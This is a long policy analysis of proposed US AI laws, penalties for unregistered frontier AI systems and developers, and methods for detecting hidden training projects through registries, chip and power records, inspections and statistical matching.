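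The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals with shutting AI systems down rather than approving them. The Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Lieu's office presents the bill partly as a replacement for the improvised use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

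The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apparently not cover a model in its first year on the market or one that its developer never offered to anyone. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

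The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on September 23, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies developing advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the human brain at most functions or could threaten humanity. Officials would find it hard to apply that definition to a hidden project, because they would need to test the model before they could show that it was superintelligent. The licensing rules for advanced AI avoid this difficulty if they depend on something measurable, such as computing power.

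Anthropic changed its position over the autumn. Its October draft bill, under which a judge would decide whether to suspend a model, drew heavy criticism. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and would give the government authority to block models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Officials could compare the pre-training assessments with outside evidence of large training runs.

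### What happens to a developer who never applies

The table shows how each bill would treat a developer who discloses nothing. It lists only the sanctions that sponsors and reporters have described, and the bills may contain others.

| Bill | Position of a developer who stays silent | Sanctions described |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Breaks the law by releasing the model | Government can block the model |
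| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Skips required tests, including those before internal use | Civil penalties, emergency halt orders, liability for a model's unintended actions against others |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Escapes evaluation until officials learn of the model | Government can block the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered only if the system meets the cost and revenue tests | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
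| Ban Superintelligence Act | Breaks the law by doing advanced development without authorization | Breakup of the company, up to 20 years in prison |

Under the SAFE AI Act, a case against a developer who skipped the required tests would probably be as simple to make as under a licensing law. The bill would also cover internal models. But officials can't place evaluators inside a company they don't know about, so the bill would help them more with finding hidden models at known laboratories than with finding unknown laboratories.

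Officials would need other ways to find an unlicensed system, such as the power to demand records or a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. Hashim and colleagues describe neither in their comparison of the three main bills. Jayapal's charter proposal might help unintentionally, because it would forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Every chartered developer would then have to get its computing from another company, which would have records of the work. A developer willing to operate without a charter could still buy its own chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress is closer to acting on chips, through measures that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill.

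An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would create a testing program in the Energy Department, according to AGORA's summary. The security company ObjectSecurity describes a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying a covered model without complying with the program. That is at least a thousand times New York's daily fine.

Even a fine of that size may not deter a developer who expects to stay hidden. The expected penalty is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If officials had a one-in-ten chance of discovering the model after a year, the expected penalty would be $36.5 million, about half of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the chip cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would increase the expected penalty to $182.5 million with the same fine.

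Prison sentences work differently from fines, because a company can't cover them from its budget. The threat of prison could make engineers refuse to join an unlicensed project. But it could also silence those who have already joined, since reporting the project would mean admitting they had worked on it. A law with criminal penalties would therefore need to protect employees who come forward, or officials could fail to hear from the people most likely to know about the model.

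## Whether unlicensed systems should be a separate legal category

Lawmakers have to decide how to treat undeclared systems that officials find. They can punish only the developer, for failing to file, or they can give the system a separate legal status that makes it unlawful to run, host or buy, even for people who had no part in the failure to file. The choice is difficult because undeclared systems differ so much, and many of them break no registration rule.

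### What the category would contain

The table sorts undeclared systems by the thresholds in New York's RAISE Act, which requires a company to register if it has a training run above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| System | Does New York's duty to register reach it? | What risk does it add? |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose developer filed late or miscounted its compute | Yes | Little, apart from the delay before officials know about the company |
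| Model from a company below the revenue threshold | No | The same as an equally capable model from a larger company |
| Open-weight model from abroad | Only if a large developer deploys or operates it in the state, and posting weights on a foreign website may not count | Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies |
| Modified copy of someone else's model | Apparently not, unless the modification itself takes computing above the threshold | More than the original, if the changes remove safeguards or add dangerous knowledge |
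| Stolen weights | Not in the thief's hands, since the thief trained nothing | High, because the holder has already broken the law and has no reason to keep the safeguards |
| Internal model | The company must register but doesn't have to list the model | Outsiders can't notice its faults, and it may leak |
| Secret private project | Yes, if the company crosses both thresholds | Unknown, because no outsider has examined it and the owner chose to hide it |
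| Secret state project | No, because the act doesn't apply to governments | Potentially the highest, and a fine won't influence it |

A developer can miss the duty in good faith, because it is often unclear which computing counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list several open questions in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, including whether to count the computing used to generate training text, since developers train models partly on text from other models. Another is whether to count the work repeated when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, which happens routinely. Suppose a company's training run takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating the training text took another 3 × 10^25. The model exceeds New York's threshold only if both are counted, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

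Modified copies are also hard to classify. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning, better prompting and links to other software can all make a model more capable after its release. If the duty to register depends on ability, officials may exempt a model and learn later that someone else's changes have put it over the registration threshold.

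When a model's weights are stolen, the model may already be registered to its rightful owner, and only the copy is illicit. State laws address theft by placing duties on the owner. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California developers must report certain cases of unauthorized access to their weights within 15 days. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that law will also require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law requires the thief to register, and adding that requirement would be pointless.

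A system can therefore be lawfully missing from New York's registry. Lawmakers who want such systems on the list have to widen the duty to file, because a harsher penalty has no effect on people who don't have to file.

### What "separate category" could mean in law

The simplest version of a separate legal category would make it an offense to operate a frontier AI system without a license or registration, whether or not the system caused harm. Showing that the model was safe would not be a defense.

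A ban on using or hosting unlicensed models extends the offense beyond developers to others, such as business customers, cloud companies that rent out chips, and websites that offer weights for download. They didn't train the models, so a fair ban has to give them a way to check whether a model is licensed. New York's public list would only partly do this, since it names developers and not their models.

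In an ordinary negligence lawsuit, an injured person must prove that the defendant was careless. A legislature could make liability stricter for undeclared systems by dropping that requirement, so that whoever ran one would have to pay for any harm it caused, however careful they had been. A developer who declared a system late but caused no harm would owe nothing under this rule. But the rule applies only after harm has occurred, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company is able to pay.

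The legislature could also let officials act on the hardware, by ordering a cloud company to stop serving a customer or by seizing the chips. This could stop a training run before there is a finished model. Because developers save copies of a model as they train it, a short suspension mainly delays them, but losing the equipment could ruin a company that turns out to have counted its compute correctly. Seizure should therefore require much stronger evidence than suspension.

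### The Carnegie proposal to ban use

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that developers confidentially describe any model above a threshold to the government. Governments would then make it unlawful "to deploy or use the services of an unregistered model".

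The ban would apply to purchasers, including individuals and government bodies, as well as developers. If the successor to GPT-4 crossed the threshold, using it would be illegal until OpenAI registered it. Customers and service providers could ask a developer for proof of registration before doing business with it.

Hadfield and colleagues also expected the rule to separate scrupulous developers from the rest. They accepted that most people who complied would mean no harm. But since the duty would be so light, they thought anyone who evaded it might deserve a closer look from law enforcement.

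The minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures would be removal from the registry, which wouldn't affect a developer who had never registered. That developer would break the ban by deploying the model, but the proposal doesn't specify the punishment.

In her 2026 paper, Hadfield compares the buyer's duty with those of employers and banks. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country, as do banks if they don't check that a business opening an account is registered. She applies the duty only to commercial purchasers, so a private person who uses a chatbot would be exempt. This improves on the 2023 version, because private users can't realistically investigate a developer and no government is going to prosecute millions of them.

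Hadfield suggests that a business might have to verify a model's registration continuously, perhaps every time its software sends the model a request. She leaves open whether a company should have to check the registration of an open-weight model it has downloaded for internal use. At the time, she considered open-weight models too small to count as frontier models, but a single new release could change that.

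### Arguments for a separate category

The main practical argument for a separate category is that a missing registry entry is easier to prove than danger. Guha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. This advantage shrinks if the defendant disputes that the threshold applied, because the prosecutor must then prove how much computing went into the model. The defendant could point to any uncertainty about how to count generated text and restarted runs.

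Supporters can also argue that nobody independent has tested an undeclared system. This is a good argument under a licensing law that makes the authority test each model. It is weaker for a registry like the Carnegie one, which requires no particular tests, so a registered model could be no better tested than an unregistered one.

Even a basic registry helps officials follow up on accident reports, though. Guha and colleagues explain that without one, officials may struggle to tell which system a report concerns, whether several reports concern the same system, and which developer to contact. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, and suggest that registration might similarly lead AI developers to improve their internal checks.

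The strongest argument for a separate category is that it gives third parties a duty they can carry out. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses, look for the customer on a list and ask questions if the name is missing, even though it can't judge whether the customer's model could help someone build a weapon. Cloud companies and business customers deal with developers officials have never heard of, so a duty on these third parties could bring in information that no penalty on developers would produce.

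### Objections and replies

Critics object that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on whether it is licensed. Guha and colleagues warn that registration criteria may track risk poorly, since better methods let smaller models match larger ones. They also doubt that registering language models is a good way to prevent biological attacks, because libraries and search engines offer similar information and governments could control laboratories and materials instead. Their comparison used models from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about later ones, but the general objection doesn't depend on it.

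The reply is that a penalty for not filing punishes the developer for withholding information officials need to find out whether a model is dangerous, so it doesn't presume that the model is. Doctors are licensed for a similar reason, since a patient can't tell beforehand whether an unlicensed surgeon will operate safely. This argument justifies a moderate penalty, but not treating every undeclared model as a threat and confiscating the hardware.

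A more serious objection is that unlicensed systems are too varied for one rule. A single penalty could hardly be harsh enough to deter a hidden project and still be reasonable for a company that miscounted. Lawmakers can address this by defining the serious offense as specific conduct, such as knowingly hiding a model or falsifying records. But that concedes a good deal to the critics, because the offense would then cover concealed systems and leave out most unlicensed ones.

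Heavy penalties can also discourage the late filings that a registry needs. Suppose a developer realizes after 100 days that it should have registered, and the fine is $1 million a day. Coming forward would cost $100 million. Staying silent for another year would raise the fine to $465 million, but with a one-in-ten chance of discovery the expected cost would be $46.5 million, so the developer does better by staying silent.

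In general, a late filer has a financial reason to come forward only if

penalty for coming forward < chance of discovery × penalty after discovery.

New York's daily fine of $1,000 fails this test too. Under the same assumptions, a company would pay $100,000 if it came forward and an expected $46,500 if it stayed silent. These sums are too small to determine a large company's decision, so the problem matters mainly for the much larger fines in some bills in Congress. A lower fine for companies that file voluntarily would solve it without reducing penalties for everyone else.

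Small and open developers could bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Guha and colleagues expect onerous registration to concentrate development in large organizations. They add that much of the public's understanding of large models comes from academic research and open projects, so burdening that work could leave officials less informed. A ban on using unlicensed systems could hurt even exempt developers, because cautious customers may avoid any small supplier that isn't on the registry.

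A high threshold partly addresses this objection, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. The registry could also record exemptions, so that a small developer could show its customers official confirmation that it doesn't have to register.

The objection about open-weight models is the hardest to answer. Once people have downloaded the weights, penalizing the developer does not remove their copies. A ban on hosting can take a model off large download sites and rented servers, which would deter businesses and casual users, but a user with a criminal purpose would keep a private copy. Enforcing the ban would also take work, since Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face alone in 2024. Most of what the law can achieve for these models therefore has to happen before release.

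### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid several of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to anyone who spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or who plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and US law often regulates the institution. Approving products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, which change slowly.

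Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model thresholds mainly because the thresholds go out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it can use more computing on each question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the two think it almost certainly fell outside a California bill of that year with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They also expect companies to keep models just below any such threshold. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

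If lawmakers took this advice, the separate category would consist of unregistered developers. Officials could show that a company should have filed without measuring the training of any particular model. A covered company's duties could extend to everything it did with AI, including internal uses. In an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and the danger might come partly from the developer's other models and systems.

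However, a $1 billion threshold would miss someone who holds stolen weights or a modified copy of a downloaded model, because the model was developed at another company's expense and the holder may have spent almost nothing on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should replace every rule about models, so a law could register developers and also forbid businesses to host or run particular models, such as those officials have identified as stolen. That category would be much smaller than "unlicensed systems", but third parties could much more easily tell which models were in it.

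### Three test cases

A company with $2 billion in revenue might leave generated text out of its compute count, find the mistake, and register 60 days late. New York could fine it $60,000, which seems about right. But under a strict ban on use, all of its business customers would also have broken the law for those 60 days, with no way of knowing about the mistake. The ban should therefore apply to customers only after the authority has published a notice that the system lacks a required entry.

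An open-weight model from abroad is harder to deal with, for example when a foreign laboratory with no local office or customers posts the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which AI abilities exist, because dozens of countries develop AI, the knowledge is public and computing power is for sale. Guha and colleagues expect evasion of licensing rules to be worst outside the United States, even if allied countries adopt similar rules.

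Hadfield answers that developers would have to register to reach the market, because buyers would have a duty to check that they had. This is a real incentive for a foreign company that sells access to its model, but a much weaker one for a laboratory that gives its weights away.

An AI law could instead require the first company that commercially hosts a foreign model to register it. Hadfield mentions a similar rule that businesses importing medical devices into the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration. The model's entry would contain little detail, because even developers who publish their weights often hide their methods and data. But it would give officials someone within their jurisdiction who could take the hosted version offline. This seems more useful than declaring the model illegal, which would mainly affect the companies most willing to cooperate.

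The third case is a company that knows its training run will cross the threshold, hides the project and uses the finished model only for its own trading. Banning purchases of the model or removing it from the registry would have no effect. Here the law needs an offense that applies to the people in charge and a power to suspend the computing as soon as officials find the run. If the company rents its chips, a duty on the cloud provider might also expose the project. This is the only one of the three cases that fits the harshest meanings of a separate category.

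### Graded penalties

Since one penalty can't suit all three cases, the law could respond according to what the developer knew and did.

| Developer's conduct | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Files late by its own choice, before any investigation | Amnesty or a small fixed fee | Developers may wait until discovery looks likely |
| Fails to file, without trying to hide | Civil fine that rises with time and repetition | A rich company may treat the fine as a cost of business |
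| Knows about the duty and hides the system | Criminal charges for those responsible, and suspension of the computing | Prosecutors must prove what people knew |

An amnesty needs limits so that it doesn't give companies a reason to delay coming forward. It could require a company to disclose everything about the system, be available to each company only once, and end when officials open an investigation. A company that waited would then risk losing the amnesty, because it couldn't know when an investigation might begin.

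Illinois will impose civil fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same maximums as New York, according to National Law Review. Such fines have little effect if officials never impose them. Guha and colleagues cite a study of US clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials in the sample had not complied with the reporting rules, even though a delay can cost thousands of dollars a day. Officials had avoided punishing anyone. A modest fine that follows automatically from a late filing would probably be more effective than a large one that officials hesitate to use.

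US law on money transmission is a useful comparison for the criminal offense. Companies that move money for other people generally need a state license and a federal registration. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1960, anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns any part of an unlicensed money transmitting business can go to prison for up to five years. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the business harmed anyone or, if the missing permission is a state license, that the defendant knew the business needed one.

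Prosecutors have since applied this rule less strictly to one new industry, digital assets. In April 2025, the Justice Department told them not to charge digital-asset businesses over a missing license or registration unless the defendant knew about the requirement and willfully violated it (NYU's *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* summarizes the policy). A senior official reaffirmed the policy in August, Mondaq reports.

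The policy covers only part of the statute. The law firm Steptoe, in *Deputy Attorney General Memorandum Ending Regulation by Prosecution*, distinguishes the parts about missing licenses and registrations from the part about transmitting money that comes from crime. Law360's *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (2025) examined the department's positions in three pending cases and predicted that it would keep prosecuting aggressively under the part about criminal money. In effect, the government now treats a digital-asset business that didn't know about the licensing and registration requirements very differently from one that handles criminal money.

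An AI law could draw the same distinction, but lawmakers should write it into the statute. A developer deciding whether to come forward can't rely on a policy for prosecutors, because the next administration may withdraw it. The US law on agents of foreign governments and other foreign principals already works this way. These agents must register within ten days of agreeing to act for a foreign principal, and willful violations can bring up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine or both, according to Guha and colleagues.

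The comparison with money transmission is imperfect. A money transmitter needs customers, who can testify that the business existed and describe what it did. A model used only inside the company that developed it may have no customers, so evidence of what the developer knew would have to come from employees or company records.

Requiring proof of knowledge also gives a company a reason not to find out how much computing it has used. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring anyone who trains models on a very large number of chips to keep a record of each run. A missing record would then be an offense even if nobody could prove the company meant to hide the model.

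## How a registry can reveal what is missing from it

Officials can use a registry to look for systems that aren't on it. They collect information that developers don't control, such as chip sales, power use or satellite images. Then they set aside whatever registered systems account for and investigate the rest. Nuclear inspectors and researchers who study fishing fleets use versions of this method. It works only if the registry records things outsiders can observe, and a list of company names contains few of them.

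### What the two sides must have in common

A match needs at least four kinds of information, and officials need each of them from the developer and from somebody else.

| | What the developer declares | Where an independent observation could come from | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Legal names, parent companies, and the customer if the chips are rented | Sales records, land registers, power contracts | A front company, or just a change of name |
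| Site | The address of every data center used | Building permits, satellite images | An undeclared building |
| Chips | Type and number | Shipping records, power use | More chips than the developer declared |
| Dates | When each training run starts and ends | Power use over time | A run that the developer left out |

Suppose a developer declares 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site that draws 12 megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 of these chips, so the site probably holds about 12,000, or 4,000 more than the developer declared. If that estimate could be off by 20% in either direction, the true number is between 9,600 and 14,400, and even the low end is more than the developer declared. But if the developer had declared 10,000 chips, the gap could be a measurement error.

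Officials can also compare the work the chips do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using the energy that reaches a data center to estimate how many operations its chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more complete version called compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, lets outsiders check the record, and then shows that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden training run.

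Suppose a data center has 20,000 A100 chips, each performing 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week at full speed. If the operator can account for 80% of a year's chip time, the chips could have performed at most about 4 × 10^25 operations in the remaining 20%. That is below New York's threshold of 10^26 but above the EU's 10^25. Three such sites could together pass New York's threshold if a developer linked them for distributed training, so officials would have to add up the unexplained time across sites.

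New York's registry supports very little of this. Its list can help officials expose an unknown company, but not an unknown project at a known one. Even a data center operator missing from the list may just rent chips to other companies, in which case it would have no duty to register. Developers must file their owners' names, which could help connect a front company to its parent. The national registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would also let officials match hardware and compute.

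### Nuclear programs and fishing fleets

Inspectors who concentrate on what a government has declared can miss undeclared work, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors mainly checked that declared nuclear material was where Iraq said it was. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex the IAEA had been visiting for years.

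In 1997, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, which extended inspections from checking that a state's declarations are correct to checking that they are also complete. A state that accepts the protocol must also describe activities such as uranium mining, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take surface samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work. Where the protocol is in force, the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use, while for most other states under inspection it draws that conclusion only about declared material.

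The extra declarations helped because they gave inspectors more to compare with other evidence. If a state reported making centrifuge parts but no enrichment, for instance, inspectors would have reason to ask what the parts were for. An AI registry could similarly cover chip purchases and data center leases as well as finished models. However, states have to agree to the protocol, and a government with a secret program has good reason not to. A domestic regulator can impose similar duties by law.

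Industrial fishing shows how much a tracking system can miss. Many ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared 53 billion AIS positions with ships that software had found in satellite images from 2017 to 2021. The study used radar because it works at night and through cloud. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels had no matching public signal, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

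These figures don't measure illegal fishing, because a ship can be missing from the data for lawful reasons. Countries require AIS only on some vessels, and satellites receive the signals poorly in some areas, so even a ship that is broadcasting may not appear. A large data center could likewise be missing from an AI registry for lawful reasons.

The radar misses vessels too. It detected more than 90% of vessels at least 50 meters long but only a little over 70% of those of 25 meters, and it missed most very small boats. The researchers also covered only about 15% of the ocean, though that area contains more than three quarters of industrial activity. An authority could estimate how many data centers its search method misses by testing how many declared ones it finds. That test would probably overstate how well the method works, since owners of declared sites have no reason to hide them.

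The vessels that broadcast their positions were not representative of the rest. AIS data alone showed similar amounts of fishing in Europe and Asia, but adding radar detections showed that Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) found large differences even within one kind of fishing. Vessels that didn't broadcast accounted for about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that undeclared AI developers resemble declared ones, or that a gap measured in one country applies in another.

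Patterns among the unmatched vessels also suggested where to look. Paolo and colleagues found the world's highest density of fishing vessels west of the Korean Peninsula, where public tracking had shown little fishing. The number of vessels peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. For AI, a cluster of unexplained data centers near one power plant, or a rise in chip imports just after a licensing law took effect, could be a similar clue.

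### Where AI is harder

Unlike uranium or ships, a model's weights can be copied without taking anything away from the original, so no stock or shipment goes missing. The copy can also run on far fewer chips than it took to train the model.

Matching can therefore find the hardware needed to train a large model or serve one to millions of people, but it is a poor way to find copies of a model. It also can't directly show what the hardware is doing. Unlike an undeclared enrichment plant, which is suspicious in itself, an unexplained data center could be doing ordinary commercial work. Many mismatches will be innocent, so it is important to know how strongly a given alert suggests an unlicensed system.

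### Estimating how many developers are missing

Officials with two independent lists of developers can estimate how many are on neither. Suppose one list, based on chip sales, has 40 names, and another, based on power contracts, has 30. They share 24 names. The power list therefore contains 24 of the 40 developers on the sales list, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all developers, its 30 names imply a total of 50:

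40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the lists contain 46 different names (40 + 30 − 24), so about four developers are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a developer neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Developers who hide on purpose violate that assumption. If ten more developers bought chips through intermediaries and generated their own power, the real total would be 60, but the lists and the estimate would stay the same. The method is therefore least reliable for the developers officials most want to find, and better at showing how many ordinary companies have overlooked the duty to file.

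Bad record-keeping makes the estimate too high instead. If four of the shared developers appear under different names on the two lists, officials will count only 20 matches and calculate a total of 60 developers, which is ten too many. This is another reason for a registry to record parent companies and trading names.

Chip smuggling shows how far known cases can fall short of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and press investigations point to chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s being smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the real total is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power doesn't appear in any known case.

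### Why most alerts are false

Hidden projects are presumably rare, so most of the sites flagged by even an accurate test will be innocent. Suppose that two of 2,000 large sites hide an AI project, and that a test flags 90% of the sites with hidden projects and 2% of the others. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two sites with hidden projects and about 40 of the 1,998 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its roughly 42 alerts will be correct.

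A second test with the same accuracy can help a great deal, but the result depends on how officials combine the two.

| Rule for investigating a site | Chance of catching a concealed site | Average number of alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 90% | 42 | 4% |
| Both tests flag it | 81% | 2.4 | 67% |
| Either test flags it | 99% | 81 | 2% |

Requiring a positive result from both tests makes an alert about fifteen times as likely to be true, but misses more concealed sites. An authority with many inspectors might prefer to follow up every alert from either test, while one with few staff, such as New York's new office, would probably have to wait until both tests were positive.

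The improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. A satellite heat sensor and an electricity meter might both flag the same cryptocurrency mine, because the mine turns a lot of electricity into heat. If the two tests always flagged the same innocent sites, requiring both would hardly reduce false alarms. A sales record showing that the building's owner bought AI chips would help more, since it doesn't depend on heat or power.

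Looking for smaller projects increases the number of false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. A test that wrongly flagged 2% of them would produce 200 to 600 false alarms, not counting other kinds of buildings.

### Six ways to check the same claim

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a more elaborate system for combining evidence. Their working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, concerns agreements between states about uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the developer claimed and that the models involved met the rules. To make sure nothing was left undeclared, they would also have to account for all the chip time at known data centers and check that nobody had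 hidden other data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest six layers of evidence, which they consider largely independent.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip did, for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
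| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, to check that declared work adds up to the total | Needs new sensors and probably a separate trusted computing cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacked records | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

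Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation. Satellite images and public information would only supplement the six layers, because the researchers consider them less robust.

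Several weak layers can be useful together. If each of the six independently had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. But whistleblower programs, interviews and, to some extent, intelligence all depend on people who know about the project, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three. If those three always failed together, they would count as one layer, and the combined chance would fall to 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%.

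The hardware layers can show that a known data center has no spare capacity for a secret run, but they cannot find an unknown one, because officials can attach network taps and power sensors only to chips they know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly separates methods for identifying covert projects from those for monitoring declared organizations and chips in its catalog of 28 mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart would mostly avoid searching for secret data centers and would instead track chips from the factory onward.

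Baker and colleagues warn that this monitoring could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit it to very large uses of computing and use technical measures to protect confidential data. A registry detailed enough for good matching carries some of the same risks, so officials would have to protect its data well.

### From an alert to proof

An authority should use more intrusive powers only as its evidence improves. If 4% of alerts are correct, 24 out of 25 flagged owners have done nothing wrong, and raiding them all would be indefensible. Officials can begin by checking their own files to see whether the site belongs to a registered developer under another name or to an exempt body such as a university.

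If that doesn't explain the site, the authority then asks the owner who uses the building, what chips it contains and why no declaration covers them. An honest company can answer easily, and most cases should end here. Asking also alerts a dishonest owner, so officials who already have strong evidence may want to secure records from other companies first.

Officials could next ask for invoices, leases, power bills and logs of training runs. They should also get some of these from chip sellers, landlords and power companies, because the owner would have to make its records agree with documents it doesn't control. A log showing little activity is hard to believe if the power company recorded a constant heavy load over the same months.

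An inspection can settle whether the chips are there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) borrows two methods from nuclear inspection. Inspectors compare a building with the design its owner declared, which could expose a secret room, and they search for items that shouldn't be there. Inspectors would also need cameras and checks on anything leaving the site, because the owner might move chips to areas they have already seen or won't visit. In the United States, officials generally need a warrant to enter business premises without consent, and two independent pieces of evidence would support an application much better than one satellite image.

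The owner may refuse to cooperate at any stage. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second approach suits domestic law better. A court shouldn't presume from a company's refusal that it trained an illegal model, but it can punish the refusal if the statute clearly required access.

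Finding 20,000 undeclared chips in an inspection proves only that somebody has a lot of computing power. To show a breach of New York's registration rule, officials would also need evidence that someone used the chips for a training run above the threshold, which would have to come from logs, saved copies of the model or employees. A rule requiring owners to declare large collections of chips would be much easier to enforce, because inspectors could prove a violation by counting the chips.

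### How likely is detection?

Published figures mostly measure how many chips officials could trace, not how likely they are to find a hidden project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips by looking for very large data centers and following manufacturers' customer records. The estimate assumes that both governments want to find the chips and can give orders to the companies that make them, so it is weak evidence of what a state regulator could find alone.

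The remaining 1.5% could still matter. Koopmanschap and Barten use a worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips, so 1.5% is about 300,000 chips. If one developer controlled all of them and each ran at the full speed of an A100, they could perform more than 10^26 operations in under two weeks. But the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and most might be doing something harmless.

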